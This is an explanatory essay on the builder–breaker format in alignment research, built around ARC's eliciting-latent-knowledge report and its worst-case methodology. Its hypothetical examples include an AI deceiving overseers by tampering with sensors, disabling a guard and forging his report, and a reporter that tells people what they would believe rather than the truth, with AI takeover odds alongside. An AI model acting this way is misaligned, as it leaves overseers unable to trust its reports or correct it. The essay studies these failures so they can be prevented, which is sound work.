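# Builder–breaker problem statements in AI alignment research

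## What a builder–breaker problem statement is

A builder–breaker problem statement is a document that describes one unsolved problem in AI alignment, states the standard a solution has to meet, and then goes through proposed solutions, giving a situation in which each one fails. It is named after the builder, who proposes a method and argues that it works, and the breaker, who describes a situation in which the method fails. The best-known example is the Alignment Research Center (ARC) report on "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), released in December 2021.

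Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people want. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the aim as powerful AI systems that reliably act as we intend. Paul Christiano, the researcher most closely tied to the builder–breaker format, defines alignment slightly differently in *AI alignment topics*, an undated note for people seeking funding, as building AI systems "which robustly advance human interests". A system could meet the first definition but not the second by doing exactly what its operator intends while harming everyone else. The difference hardly matters for ELK, because the problem there arises earlier, when people cannot find out what a system's plan would do.

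A research agenda is a document in which a person or group explains what they think the field should work on and why. There are many agendas, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a yearly directory, organizes about 800 links, though its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry. Many agendas are lists of topics. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* is a "list of research ideas" that an international fund wants to fund, and researchers pick an item and apply. UK AISI's own alignment team instead takes a promising approach, sketches an argument that a system built that way would be safe, and looks for holes in the argument. It hopes to hand these holes to other fields as well-defined subproblems. Other groups publish plans that commit them to certain results by certain dates.

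The ELK report poses a single problem, and most of it covers methods that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) considers insufficient. *ARC's first technical report*, which announced it, described the main contribution as "many possible approaches to the problem", along with a more precise account of why the problem seems hard. From the refutations, a newcomer can learn which ideas have already failed and what any new idea must survive. Holden Karnofsky, who had commented on a draft, argued in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that they also make the task smaller. He told people wondering whether they could contribute that they had to come up with one plausible move in a game, with several earlier moves to copy from, rather than solve a whole open problem.

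### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduces its problem with a story about a diamond kept in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators, such as locks and traps. Together, the sensors and actuators can stop even a sophisticated robbery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate all the actuators, so leaves that to an AI system.

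The system's core is a predictor that takes what the camera has shown so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would show if the SmartVault carried out those actions. People watch and judge these predicted videos, and a second model learns to imitate their judgements. A search procedure then considers many action sequences and picks one whose predicted video looks good. Nobody has to understand the actions, and many are far too complicated for a person to follow.

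The weakness is that people judge only the video. One sequence of actions keeps the diamond on its pedestal. Another lets a thief swap it for a fake, or ends with a tampered camera that still shows a diamond after the real one is gone. If the videos look the same, people rate them the same, so the search won't reliably select the plan that keeps the diamond safe.

The owner could install more cameras and have them watch one another. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but do not want to rely on it. It may stop working once the plans become sophisticated enough, and the owner would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system. A guard who walks in to check is effectively another sensor, and in the worst case the system incapacitates the guard and writes the guard's report itself. The owner could also refuse to use an AI that picks plans nobody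 understands. But if such systems are very effective, somebody else will have a strong incentive to build one.

The alternative in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" starts from the fact that the predictor gets the video right. Suppose the camera will show a diamond because a robber is going to tamper with the camera. The predictor could hardly forecast that picture correctly unless its computation took the tampering into account. The report calls this latent knowledge, meaning information that the model uses to make its predictions but that does not appear in them. Whether a diamond is on a pedestal is a physical fact, and one can ask about it without settling whether the AI is "trying" to deceive anyone. ELK is the problem of training the model to report such facts when people cannot check the answer.

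To get answers out of the predictor, the designers attach a reporter to it. The reporter is an added part of the model that uses the predictor's inferences about what is going on to answer questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The designers train it on questions with known answers, which people can supply only for situations they understand. So the designers first try putting a weak AI in charge of the actuators, because people can follow its every action and its attempts at tampering are obvious. People answer questions about these easy cases, the reporter learns from their answers, and the designers hope it will keep answering truthfully in hard cases.

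At least two very different reporters would pass this training perfectly. The *direct translator* puts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. For example, the predictor might track what occupies each point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" or "out of the country". The direct translator finds the diamond's location and names the human category that location falls under. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the video to work out what a person who had seen them would believe, and answers with that.

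In the easy cases the person is right, so both reporters give the same answers and score the same. Their answers differ when the tampering is too good for a person to notice. The direct translator then answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there. A human simulator therefore leaves the owner with the original problem, because the search will still favour plans that fool people.

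Nothing in the training data favours the direct translator. The human simulator predicts what people would say, and the labels came from people, so if a person mislabels a case, the simulator copies the mistake and scores better than the translator. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such errors aside, because the problem is hard enough without them. With perfect labels the two reporters score equally well, and nobody knows which of them gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model to reduce its errors, would find. Asking the reporter whether it is being honest doesn't help either. In an imaginary exchange in the essay *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a questioner asks this, and a model that calculates what the human is most likely to believe replies that it is being honest.

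Christiano and colleagues list several statements of this difficulty from the preceding ten years, including "ontology identification" (finding how the concepts in an AI's model of the world correspond to human ones) and the "pointers problem", which they regard as essentially equivalent. They claim to add a more precise discussion of the problem, possible approaches to it, and why it appears to be hard.

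### The two roles and one round

The story so far contains one round of the game. The builder proposed training the reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence. The breaker replies with a test case, a hypothetical world specified only as far as needed. Here, the predictor and the human each reason with a different Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The builder says the training should produce the direct translator in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that it might produce instead, the human simulator. The builder may then dispute the scenario, either by asking for more detail and pointing out a contradiction or by arguing that the training would find the good reporter. If the builder succeeds, the breaker has to look for a new counterexample (a test case together with the bad behaviour the proposal would produce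 in it). Otherwise, the builder needs a new method.

The breaker's example must show the model giving a clearly wrong answer to a question whose right answer it knows, but the example need not be likely. Working in the worst case means that one plausible counterexample rules a proposal out. Plenty of alignment work deliberately aims lower. The entry in *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* on steering language models, which means changing their internal representations while they run, lists its target as the "Average Case".

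ARC hopes the game will end in one of two ways. Its researchers will either find a method that survives every attack they can think of and is ready for practical tests, or find a test case that defeats every method and makes them doubt that the problem has a solution.

### Where the format came from

Christiano led the language-model alignment team at OpenAI before moving to ARC (Filan, 2021). *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021) describes his way of working without using the names "builder" and "breaker". He alternated between thinking of a plausible alignment algorithm and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails. By failure he meant above all "egregious misalignment", in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction.

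The post goes through three examples, each a response to the one before.

1. **Human feedback.** An AI predicts what its cameras will show, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI searches for plans that lead to high ratings. In the failure story it finds a plan that covertly gathers resources and uses them to feed the cameras a convincing fiction. This is the SmartVault without the diamond.
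2. **Iterated amplification.** AI assistants help the people who do the rating, for instance by pointing out consequences they missed. In the failure story the AI's model of the world contains facts about off-screen events that the assistants cannot reach, because the work of finding that model does not break into pieces small enough to delegate.
3. **Imitative generalisation.** Here the search is for a model of the world that people can understand and that also predicts the data well. Christiano imagined an AI that models everything at the level of atoms and learns to read its data off the simulation, with no explicit account of how atoms relate to the things people care about.

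The third story turned out to be inconsistent, because no computer can run a detailed physical simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. Christiano then weakened the story so that the AI's model only had to be lower-level than the human one, or simply alien, and the difficulty came back. In the later vocabulary, the builder had shown that the breaker's test case was inconsistent, and the breaker had repaired it.

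Christiano, Ajeya Cotra (then at the funder Open Philanthropy) and Mark Xu published the ELK report in December 2021, and they describe its method as essentially the one in Christiano's post. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a prize contest for new proposals in January and February 2022 and counted 197 entries.

The report also acknowledges a similar, older method, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2015 "methodology of foreseeable difficulties." It describes its own approach as more concerned with the day-to-day process of research than with the underlying philosophy, and as more willing to accept strange and unlikely counterexamples. It does not claim that this approach is necessary for aligning powerful AI. In the report, the approach has roughly the role that proof has in mathematics or experiment has in the empirical sciences.

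The alignment researcher Abram Demski does not consider the builder–breaker method very new. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, he writes that it is to an extent "just the ordinary philosophical method", especially that of analytic philosophy, and that other research areas follow a similar pattern. *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* likewise treats Christiano's post and the report's section on method as two high-level descriptions of the basic loop of theoretical research. Demski still found that having the procedure written out clarified some things for him.

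Demski notes that someone who has read a lot of alignment literature could easily conclude that researchers are confident that AI systems trained on rewards will "wirehead", that is, seize control of the reward signal itself. Such statements are breaker's moves, not forecasts. They mean that the rewards alone cannot rule out wireheading. If a builder proposed a plan that depended on wireheading, the breaker would ask what happens when the system does not do it. The human simulator should be read the same way. The ELK report argues that the simple training method does nothing to exclude a human simulator, but does not prove that training would produce one.

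Demski also prefers to see the game as cooperative. The players are safety researchers who all want plans that avoid catastrophe, and each role guards against a different kind of error. The breaker guards against false positives, plans that the players judge safe but that would fail in reality, while the builder guards against false negatives, workable plans rejected too early. Demski therefore thinks a breaker should give the builder useful criticism, a counterexample that targets a proposal's central idea and also rules out as many similar proposals as possible. An objection to a technical detail can then be good news, since a breaker who thought the whole plan doomed should have given a broader counterexample, if there was one.

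The ELK report uses the language of winning, but the process it describes fits Demski's reading. Work usually starts from a loose idea that covers many possible training methods, and the breaker tries to defeat all of them at once. When that proves difficult, the builder fills in more details to make the breaker's job easier.

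## Writing the problem so that a failure can be recognised

The game is only useful if the players can agree that a proposal has failed. Otherwise a round can end in an argument about whether the reporter's answer was false or whether the predictor knew the truth. Whoever writes the problem statement can prevent most of these arguments by choosing the question carefully, and much of the ELK report consists of such choices.

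### Keeping the question narrow

Christiano and colleagues restrict their problem to questions that already mean something to the person asking, and whose right answer would be obvious to anyone who understood the situation. They call this restricted problem narrow ELK. It excludes a case where a thief replaces the diamond's atoms one by one with other carbon atoms over many years. People would disagree about whether he had stolen the diamond, so a reporter that answers "no" hasn't clearly given a false answer. It includes a case where he quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with the real one, because anyone who knew what happened would call that theft. The theft may involve technology the person asking has never heard of, since they only need to know what it means for the diamond to be gone.

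The reporter has to be right about why things look normal. An AI might describe the world as constantly changing physical fields, with no notion of a chair that persists. Someone asks it at 7:06 whether this is the chair they were sitting on a minute ago. If nothing has happened to the chair, the reporter should answer yes, because "it's the same chair" is how people explain why it looks the same as before. If somebody replaced the chair with a lookalike at 7:05, the reporter must not answer that the chair has been there all along. The same applies if somebody replaced it piece by piece, because even if the result is arguably still the same chair, it is false that nothing has happened to it.

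The restriction deliberately allows a reporter to omit some strange facts. In another of the report's examples, Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and tiny machines in his neurons make him say 7. A narrow reporter may attribute this to chance, since Alice had no better explanation herself. But if she asks him for the capital of France and a machine in a hollowed-out part of his brain produces "Paris", the reporter is not allowed to say that Bob learned it in school, because that is the definite explanation Alice has in mind and it is wrong.

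This seems to leave out some of the harm that people most fear from powerful AI. Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advert so well designed that a viewer decides five years later to devote their life to making paperclips. The viewer would never notice anything wrong, and a narrow reporter would not have to warn them. The proposed defence is separate from ELK. The AI would compare the viewer with versions of the same person who had watched other, equally innocent-looking adverts, and would give little weight to the one version with the odd conclusion. Christiano and colleagues do not know whether this can work. It requires knowing what would have happened otherwise, and they think finding that out may be a separate open problem.

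They still think there is a good chance that the narrow version is enough. An AI that keeps people alive and well leaves them time to settle the harder questions later, and if it ever becomes unclear whether people are alive and well, something has already gone wrong. This argument is much less secure than their reason for starting with narrow questions, which is that no method yet handles the quick swap in the worst case, so there is little point in rejecting methods for missing the advert. That reason holds whether or not the narrow version is enough.

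### What the breaker has to show

To win a round, the breaker has to show that the model understood the question, that its answer was unambiguously wrong, and that it knew the answer was wrong. Suppose a plan replaces the diamond with a convincing fake. The predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond, and when someone asks whether the diamond is still in the room, the reporter answers "yes".

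The model understands the question if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question meant to clarify what the words mean. For example, it can predict that people who learned of the swap would say the diamond was no longer in the room. Without this condition, the model might have answered "yes" because it misunderstood the English, and the builder could reply that a more capable model would not make that mistake.

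The breaker should choose a theft in which somebody carries the diamond out of the building, rather than the atom-by-atom theft. The answer is then unambiguously wrong because the diamond is somewhere else.

The forecast is evidence that the predictor represents the swap. It forecasts a diamond on camera because it represents the fake as being there, so it gets the visible effects of the swap right while the reporter's answer denies the swap. If the predictor had instead missed the theft and forecast a diamond because it represented the real one as still on the pedestal, the reporter's "yes" would accurately report the predictor's error, and a solution to ELK would not correct it.

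Knowledge is the hardest of the three to define, and an appendix to the report gives further tests for it. The fact has to matter for the model's predictions. Some part of the model's computation has to track the fact reliably, and the predictions have to be good partly because of this tracking. That part must also have helped on the specific input under discussion, which means the model's prediction has to score clearly better in the real world than it would in "some kind of counterfactual" where the reporter's answer was right.

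That last test works poorly on a perfect fake, because the camera would have shown the same picture if the real diamond had stayed on its pedestal, and the same forecast would have scored just as well. The test works better on a question about tampering. Suppose a thief empties the pedestal after hacking the camera, and the reporter denies that anyone has touched the camera. If the camera had been working, it would have shown the theft, and the forecast of an undisturbed diamond would have been badly wrong. Christiano and colleagues do not present their tests as a definition. A breaker who meets all of them has a strong case, but the builder may still argue that the model did not really know.

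### The cost limit

A builder who could spend any amount, or give up any amount of performance, would win easily. The report therefore compares every proposal with an *unaligned benchmark*, the system that a developer would train without the safety method. For the SmartVault this is the predictor alone. Call it *M*, and let *L* be its loss, the score for its errors that training tries to make small. The builder has to supply a modified model *M*⁺, which does everything *M* does and can then answer a question in ordinary language, along with a way to train it. The result has to meet four conditions:

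- Training *M*⁺ takes a similar amount of computation to training *M*.
- *M*⁺ runs in a similar time.
- When nobody asks it a question, its loss *L* is similar to that of *M*.
- When somebody does ask, it does not give an answer *A* that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another answer *A′*.

These conditions rule out several trivial solutions. The owner could use a predictor so weak that people can follow all its plans, but its loss would be too high. The model could simulate years of human research before each answer, but it would run too slowly. A reporter could avoid false answers by replying "I don't know" to everything. This presumably violates the last condition, because a model that contains the information that the diamond is gone also contains the information that "no" is a better answer.

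A more serious proposal is to train AI assistants that teach people everything the predictor has learned. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. They find it very plausible that the explaining model would cost significantly more to train. If the same holds for the SmartVault, the assistants would exceed the training budget before teaching people enough.

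The limit exists because developers would be tempted to skip an expensive safety method. A reader who expects governments to make every developer use the safe version could relax the limit, which would make the problem easier.

"Similar" has no numerical definition. Ideally, according to a footnote, the extra resources needed would grow more slowly than the benchmark's own. For example, if the extra were the square root of what the benchmark uses, the aligned version would need 10 more units than a 100-unit benchmark (10 per cent) and 100 more than a 10,000-unit benchmark (1 per cent). Christiano expects theory to leave part of this open. In *My research methodology* he describes a case where researchers have argued that the aligned version is harder only by a bounded amount, but still need experiments to find out whether it takes 1.01 times the resources or 101 times.

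### A simple stand-in for the model

Nobody understands a large trained network well enough to argue step by step about what a reporter attached to it would do, so the breaker describes a simpler predictor. In the ELK report this is a Bayes net, the network of variables and arrows from the opening round. Each variable has a rule that gives the probability of its values, given the values of the variables pointing to it. Fixing the observed variables determines how likely each value of the others is.

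The predictor fixes the variables for the first part of the video and the actions, calculates the probabilities of the rest, and uses them to predict the second part of the video. The variables in between can be as broad as "Is the diamond in the room?" or as detailed as the voltage on a wire. If the prediction involves a robber hacking the camera, the players can point to the part of the net that represents the hack. People have their own Bayes net, and the direct translator is a set of functions that compute the human variables from the predictor's variables. The breaker has to describe how the predictor works and how people answer questions, but can leave out almost everything else about the world, such as who is president.

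No one involved thinks that a real network is just a Bayes net, and the next section takes up the objection that such worlds are too unrealistic to count. The problem statement needs only a rule about which worlds the breaker may use. Christiano and colleagues allow the Bayes net because it is neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible. The builder may object that a simplification has removed something important, such as a feature of how people learn, and the breaker then has to produce a test case that includes it. Their report also excludes arbitrary failures, such as a reporter that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, in which case it says "banana". They expect any realistic regulariser (a term added to the training objective to favour one kind of solution) to prevent those already.

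The builder is not allowed to rely on the predictor being a Bayes net. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) rules for its 2022 contest, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, describe the Bayes net as "just one test case". ARC also considers others, such as a predictor that makes logical deductions from premises generated by a neural network.

Players leave out many details, just as mathematicians leave steps out of a proof when they expect they could write it in full. The ELK report's rule is that players should always be able to get more precise if needed. If a breaker tries to fill in the details of a vague counterexample and can't, the players have trusted their intuitions too far.

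The report applies its own rule most fully in an appendix set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell with exactly three becomes alive, and every other cell is dead in the next step. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in large blocks of the grid. From these counts they infer objects, such as one with five cells that moves diagonally. The predictor considers possible histories of the whole grid, discards those that contradict the observations, and gives each of the others a probability.

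Somebody asks how likely a certain object is to be at a certain place and time. The direct translator looks up which pattern of cells the object's name stands for and adds up the probabilities of the histories that have this pattern there. The human simulator takes the counts from each history and works out what a person who had seen only those counts would conclude. Both reporters are short programs, so we can compare their lengths. The translator has to store every cell of each pattern, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the objects. The human rules about how objects behave grow more slowly, so for large enough objects the human simulator may be the simpler program, which is a problem for any method that favours simple reporters.

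Even this version is unfinished. Several functions in the appendix contain only a comment describing what they should do. The function for human reasoning starts from the predictor's beliefs, evidently by mistake, although the authors have just defined a separate function for human beliefs. The example is still good evidence that a vague story about diamonds can become a program with some more work.

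Builders can be vague as well. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, a critic of Christiano's earlier work on iterated amplification complained of "a lot of free variables". Christiano's replies would answer one objection but seemed to the critic to make other difficulties worse, and the critic could see no single setting of the variables that made the whole scheme work. The contest rules contain two remedies. A builder who submitted a broad idea also had to include either a counterexample that defeated the whole category or one specific version that the judges could understand precisely. The proposal also had to work in a world with all the known difficulties at once, unless the builder could argue that some were impossible or inconsistent with each other. A builder therefore could not assume one kind of predictor to answer the first objection and another kind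 to answer the second.

### When the game is over

ARC hopes to end up with either a method that nobody can break or a hard case that defeats every method. How much an unbroken method is worth depends on how good the breakers are. A commenter on *My research methodology* noticed that Christiano is looking for a method for which nobody can think of a plausible failure, which is a weaker requirement than a method with no plausible failure. At best, Christiano expects convincing arguments and "some years of trying-and-failing" to find a failure story, not a proof of safety, and he expects far more practical work than theory to follow. Even if the builder wins, then, the method alone would not justify deploying a powerful system.

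A hard case on which every method fails would also be a result. Christiano would then try to combine the failure stories into one account of why alignment might be impossible, and look for an assumption about the world that would make it possible again. The same reader compared this to Nancy Lynch's description of how she and her colleagues in distributed computing theory look for impossibility proofs. They alternate between trying to prove that a task is impossible and trying to find an algorithm for it, switching when they get stuck. Lynch's process ends in a theorem, but a hard case for ELK shows only that the methods people have thought of fail, so a new one might still work.

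The game could also end in a draw if a method never produces a clear failure, only cases where people look at the answer and can't decide whether it was a mistake. Christiano and colleagues say they would consider such a method very promising, and possibly good enough for safe deployment. Stating this in advance is useful because the players would otherwise have to decide how to count such cases when one of them already has a favourite method to defend.

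### Is the problem too vague?

A theorist could still object that the two most important words, "plausible" and "knows", are undefined. Christiano largely concedes this in *My research methodology*, where he calls the problem statement "incredibly imprecise" and counts this as a big reason to be more sceptical about alignment than about other theoretical problems. The ELK report likewise has no formal definition of knowledge. It doesn't really expect a formal definition of the problem before someone solves it, and until then it leaves the decision to human judgement, which it calls unsatisfying.

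There is at least a working rule for "plausible". When Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked how to tell that a failure story is good enough to send the builder back to work, Christiano replied that a story is "basically plausible until proven implausible". This puts the burden of proof on the builder. A breaker might claim that people could never learn a certain fact in time, and then answer "no" whenever the builder asks whether a given experiment would reveal it. To rule the story out, the builder has to find a contradiction in those answers.

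A second reader pointed out that the problem changes with how many stories count as plausible. If nearly all do, the builder has to rule out everything that is logically and physically possible, and if few do, the problem becomes ordinary work on what is likely to happen. Christiano agreed that there is a spectrum and saw no need for a firm cutoff. That may be fine for three people who play the game together every day, but it makes things harder for an outsider who needs to know why a proposal lost.

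The vagueness of "knows" is a more one-sided problem, because it mainly affects the builder. The breaker can defeat a proposal with one case that everybody recognises as knowledge, such as the fake diamond. To be sure that a proposal succeeds, the builder would have to cover every case of knowledge, including the doubtful ones, which would require the missing definition. So the vagueness matters little while every method fails on clear cases, as all of them did when the report came out, but it would matter a great deal to anyone who claimed a solution. Christiano and colleagues think the field will have made significant progress by the time anyone has to argue about what the model really knew. That seems right, but it leaves the difficulty until the stage when a wrong answer would be most dangerous.

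Christiano's main reply is an example from cryptography. In his account, early researchers in modern cryptography reasoned with stories about how someone learns something about your secret, and only gradually turned these stories into definitions like *semantic security*. Roughly, an encryption scheme is semantically secure if seeing an encrypted message barely helps an attacker with limited computing power work out anything about the original. He says people likewise worked on interactive and zero-knowledge proofs with intuitive ideas of "cheating" and "learning" before they had formal ones.

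Theorists who study algorithms also begin with a vague hard case, such as a graph made of two dense clusters with two edges between them, and guess how the algorithm would fail on it. They can trust such guesses because they have often filled in the details and seen what happened. ELK researchers can practise by filling in the details of cases that use Bayes nets and grids of cells.

The analogy with theoretical computer science is weaker when it comes to the objects each field studies. Christiano admits that one can never specify a story about the world completely, as one can a graph, so a traditional theorist has better grounds for deciding what counts as a hard case. The definition of semantic security needs only mathematical objects, namely messages, encrypted messages and algorithms, whereas a definition of what the predictor knows about the diamond would have to connect a computation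 to a stone in a room. Christiano also notes that most parts of theoretical computer science leave the informal stage quickly. He suspects that this is partly a matter of taste, and that too few people have done this kind of work in alignment for a fair comparison. A few successes from cryptography can't show how often informal ideas become precise, because the ideas that never do tend to be forgotten.

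In the comments on the same post, Wei Dai drew the opposite lesson and asked why the analogy did not make Christiano much more pessimistic. Dai worried that researchers might never become very confident in their definitions, assumptions and proofs. Christiano answered that in his experience theorists can easily describe attacks that a practical system's security proof does not cover, and that people mostly don't care enough to fix them. As a test he proposed SSH, a common protocol for logging in to remote computers, and guessed that somebody already knew of a material weakness in its security proof. He also doubted that the analogy carries over in this respect, because alignment is more about not creating an adversary than about withstanding one. But he said he might become more pessimistic if he worked through real cases where an analysis had been subtly wrong.

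Dai's worry would remain even if ELK had its own version of semantic security, since a proof covers only the situations that the definition describes. Cryptography gives researchers a good reason to start before they have definitions, but a much weaker reason to expect that they will find the right ones. A later section covers attempts to write such definitions.

### A checklist for new statements

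Someone who wants to write a problem in this format, or to decide whether one is worth working on, could ask the following.

- Would people who knew all the facts of a case agree that the answer was wrong, without settling a philosophical question first?
- Does the author say what a breaker has to show, and work through at least one failure in full?
- Which system is the benchmark, and how much extra cost is too much? ELK answers only half of this.
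- Do the written rules exclude the laziest solutions, such as a weaker model or one that always answers "I don't know"?
- Is there a test case simple enough to work through by hand, and could somebody turn it into a program?
- When the players disagree about whether a test case is plausible, who has to prove their point?
- What would count as a solution, as evidence that there is none, and as a draw?

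## Deciding whether to demand a worst-case solution

In the ELK game, a training method that would work in nine out of ten possible futures still loses. Christiano and his colleagues chose this strict rule because they feared that a less demanding method would stop working as AI systems improved, and because they thought the worst-case version of the problem might be easier to work on.

### Why the harder problem might be easier

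Most ways of preventing egregious misalignment depend on facts about neural networks that nobody knows yet, such as what they learn, how they generalise and how both change as the networks grow. In *My research methodology*, Christiano wants a method that works however these facts turn out. He expects the search for one to move quickly, because it is often easier to think of one way a method could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice. In the SmartVault example, the breaker only had to describe the human simulator. To find out which reporter a real network learns, researchers would have to train the network and check its answers in cases that people cannot judge. Christiano and colleagues say they can examine many training strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement and test one.

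The breaker can also choose very simple or extreme cases. A method that has to work in every case has to work when the predictor is a small Bayes net, so the players can examine it in that case and follow every step. Because the players consider such a wide range of cases, a method that survives has a good chance of working even if nobody can foresee what future AI will look like or how fast it will arrive.

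A commenter on Christiano's post compared the procedure with "counterexample-guided" techniques in programming-language research. The players want to show that a single method is safe in every plausible world.

1. Choose a method *m* and start an empty list of worlds.
2. Look for a world in which *m* fails. If there is none, stop.
3. Add that world to the list, and look for a new *m* that is safe in every world on the list.
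4. Go back to step 2.

Step 2 involves only one method and step 3 only a short list of worlds, so nobody has to search over all methods and all worlds at once. A computer program that works this way can often establish that no failing world is left, but when the ELK players can't think of another failing world, one may still exist.

Another commenter thought the promise of speed was misleading. A solution has to hold for every plausible story, and showing that would presumably require understanding how the model behaves, which is the slow work the game was supposed to avoid. Christiano answered that the players can move fast until they have a method whose failures are hard to think of, which he said was a long way off. He suspected that such a method would have the right basic shape, but left open how close it would be to one that works. His claim of speed therefore applies to rejecting methods,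 and accepting one could still take years.

The other motive for demanding a worst-case solution is Christiano and colleagues' worry that a method that works for human-level AI may break down soon afterwards. For example, any method that relies on AI being unable to outsmart people could fail very quickly once AI systems become superhuman in important areas. Researchers may find it hard to study the failure, or to get a clear warning of it, until the danger is close. If progress is fast, they may then have no time to develop another method.

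In 2021 Christiano estimated a 25 to 50 per cent chance of finding an alignment strategy for which nobody can come up with a plausible failure story. For ELK, he gave perhaps a 50 per cent chance that a worst-case solution is possible, and a 25 per cent chance that major progress would change the outlook within a year, though his co-authors held different views. He also thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work would matter, which is one reason he wanted people to do theoretical and empirical work at the same time.

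### Separate reasons for assuming the worst

According to Buck Shlegeris's *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), people who assume the worst in AI safety do so for several reasons and often confuse them. Each reason calls for a different answer to the objection that a scenario is far-fetched.

| Reason | Example | Answer to "that's far-fetched" |
|---|---|---|
| Something is searching for your mistakes | Ten smart people check a misaligned AI's plans for hidden traps, and it finds one they miss | It is a strange action, but a powerful search selects for actions like it |
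| Most of the possibilities are bad | Training does not look for misaligned models, but most of the models it could find are misaligned | Then let us argue about how common the bad ones are |
| You want a general solution | Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message | Perhaps, but a solution for this case should also work in easier ones |
| Your work matters most in bad worlds | Someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely prepares for worse scenarios than they expect | I agree that it is unlikely, but this is where I can make the most difference |
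| Many small dangers add up | A terrorist joins the team that labels the training data, and there may be 100 scenarios as plausible as this one | It probably won't happen, but we should still try to prevent all of them |

Ryan Greenblatt, who commented on a draft, added that people generally plan too optimistically. Mary Phuong suggested reducing the list to two questions: when to believe that things will go badly, and when to focus on the worlds where they do.

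Christiano and colleagues demand a worst-case solution in ELK mainly because they want a general one. They let the breaker assume a human simulator for the same reason that a cryptographer assumes an eavesdropper.

The procedure that picks the SmartVault's actions also searches for mistakes. Once people consult a reporter, this search favours plans about which the reporter gives reassuring answers. A reporter that is wrong only in rare cases could therefore still be dangerous, because the search would steer towards those cases.

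Training the reporter is different, because gradient descent is not optimizing for a reporter that misleads people. Shlegeris had confused these two situations until shortly before he wrote his post. If a misaligned AI is already running, blocking some of its strategies achieves little, since it will use the others. But if misaligned models are only possible results of training, the risk depends on how often training produces them. By this reasoning, claiming that the simple training method is likely to fail requires evidence about what networks tend to learn.

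Whether the fourth reason applies depends on how likely one thinks catastrophe is. Shlegeris supposes that humanity's chance of success follows a logistic curve, *p* = 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *d*)), where *a* is the amount of alignment progress and *d* is the difficulty of the problem. As *a* increases, *p* rises at the rate *p*(1 − *p*). This rate is 0.25 when the chance of success is 50 per cent and about 0.01 when it is 1 or 99 per cent, so the same small amount of progress raises *p* roughly 25 times as much at 50 per cent as at either extreme. Someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely should therefore work on worlds that are worse than they expect, and someone who thinks it nearly certain should work on better ones. Christiano is in the first group, since *Returning to ARC*, his 2026 statement on returning as the organisation's executive director, implies that he puts the probability of an AI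 takeover at around 20 to 30 per cent.

The fifth reason hardly applies, because the human simulator is a single problem that recurs across proposals, and preventing many smaller accidents would not remove it.

### Five places to stop

Worst-case research is less strict than it sounds. A reader commenting on *My research methodology* distinguished five standards by what researchers require before they are satisfied.

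1. Naive alignment: they can tell a story about how the method works.
2. Typical-case alignment: they have tried hard to think of failures, and failure still does not seem the most likely outcome.
3. Worst-case alignment: they have tried hard and cannot think of a plausible failure.
4. Ordinary paranoia: they cannot think of any failure that is logically and physically possible.
5. Security mindset: they can also write out an argument that the method won't fail, using concrete premises that are each very likely to be true and that do not rely on value-laden concepts.

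The reader expected many AI laboratories to stop at the first standard, and the better ones, with large and respected safety teams, to stop at the second. The reader associated the fifth with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.

Christiano saw little difference between the third standard and the fourth, because he expected the most plausible remaining failure to become less plausible as the work continues, until it is obviously not going to happen. He regarded the fifth as a later stopping point in the same process. If researchers search long enough without finding a failure story, they can ask why such stories seem impossible and try to turn the answer into an argument. He thought experiments were more likely to replace this kind of theory the further researchers go.

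In ELK, a researcher using the typical-case standard could accept the simple training method because the direct translator seems the more likely result, but one using the worst-case standard has to explain why training would not produce the human simulator. Even a method that met the worst-case standard would lack the written argument that the fifth standard requires.

### "Nothing could meet this standard"

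Many people told Christiano that his task was impossible because any algorithm will surely fail under some conditions. He counted feasibility among his biggest concerns and said he based his odds of success largely on "a soup of optimistic intuitions".

One of these intuitions is about the kind of failure Christiano wants to prevent. Suppose that unzipping a malicious file lets it record your every keystroke and send the record to a stranger. He thinks we should be able to write software that reliably prevents this, whatever the facts about how compression works. He doesn't have the same intuition about designing a bridge that stays up even in the worst case. Few failures differ so clearly from what people want that we can hope to rule them out completely, but he thinks an AI deceiving its makers and resisting correction is one of them.

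In an earlier version of the post, Christiano called this failure "strange". A commenter objected that it is the default result of optimising for almost anything, and that nobody could yet write code that avoids it. Christiano changed the wording. He agreed that the failure is in some sense the default without extensive countermeasures, and that it isn't easy to avoid just because it is clearly different from what we want. So the comparison with software gives some reason to think that the goal makes sense, but little support for odds as high as 50 per cent.

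In the comments on Shlegeris's post, a researcher who had written a doctoral thesis about worst-case assumptions raised a more technical version of the objection. The researcher expected most such assumptions to make the alignment problem impossible. The "no free lunch" theorem is a similar result in machine learning. Roughly, it says that if every possible pattern in the data is equally likely, no learning method predicts unseen cases better than any other. A method that does well on some patterns must do badly on others, so none is guaranteed to predict well in the worst case.

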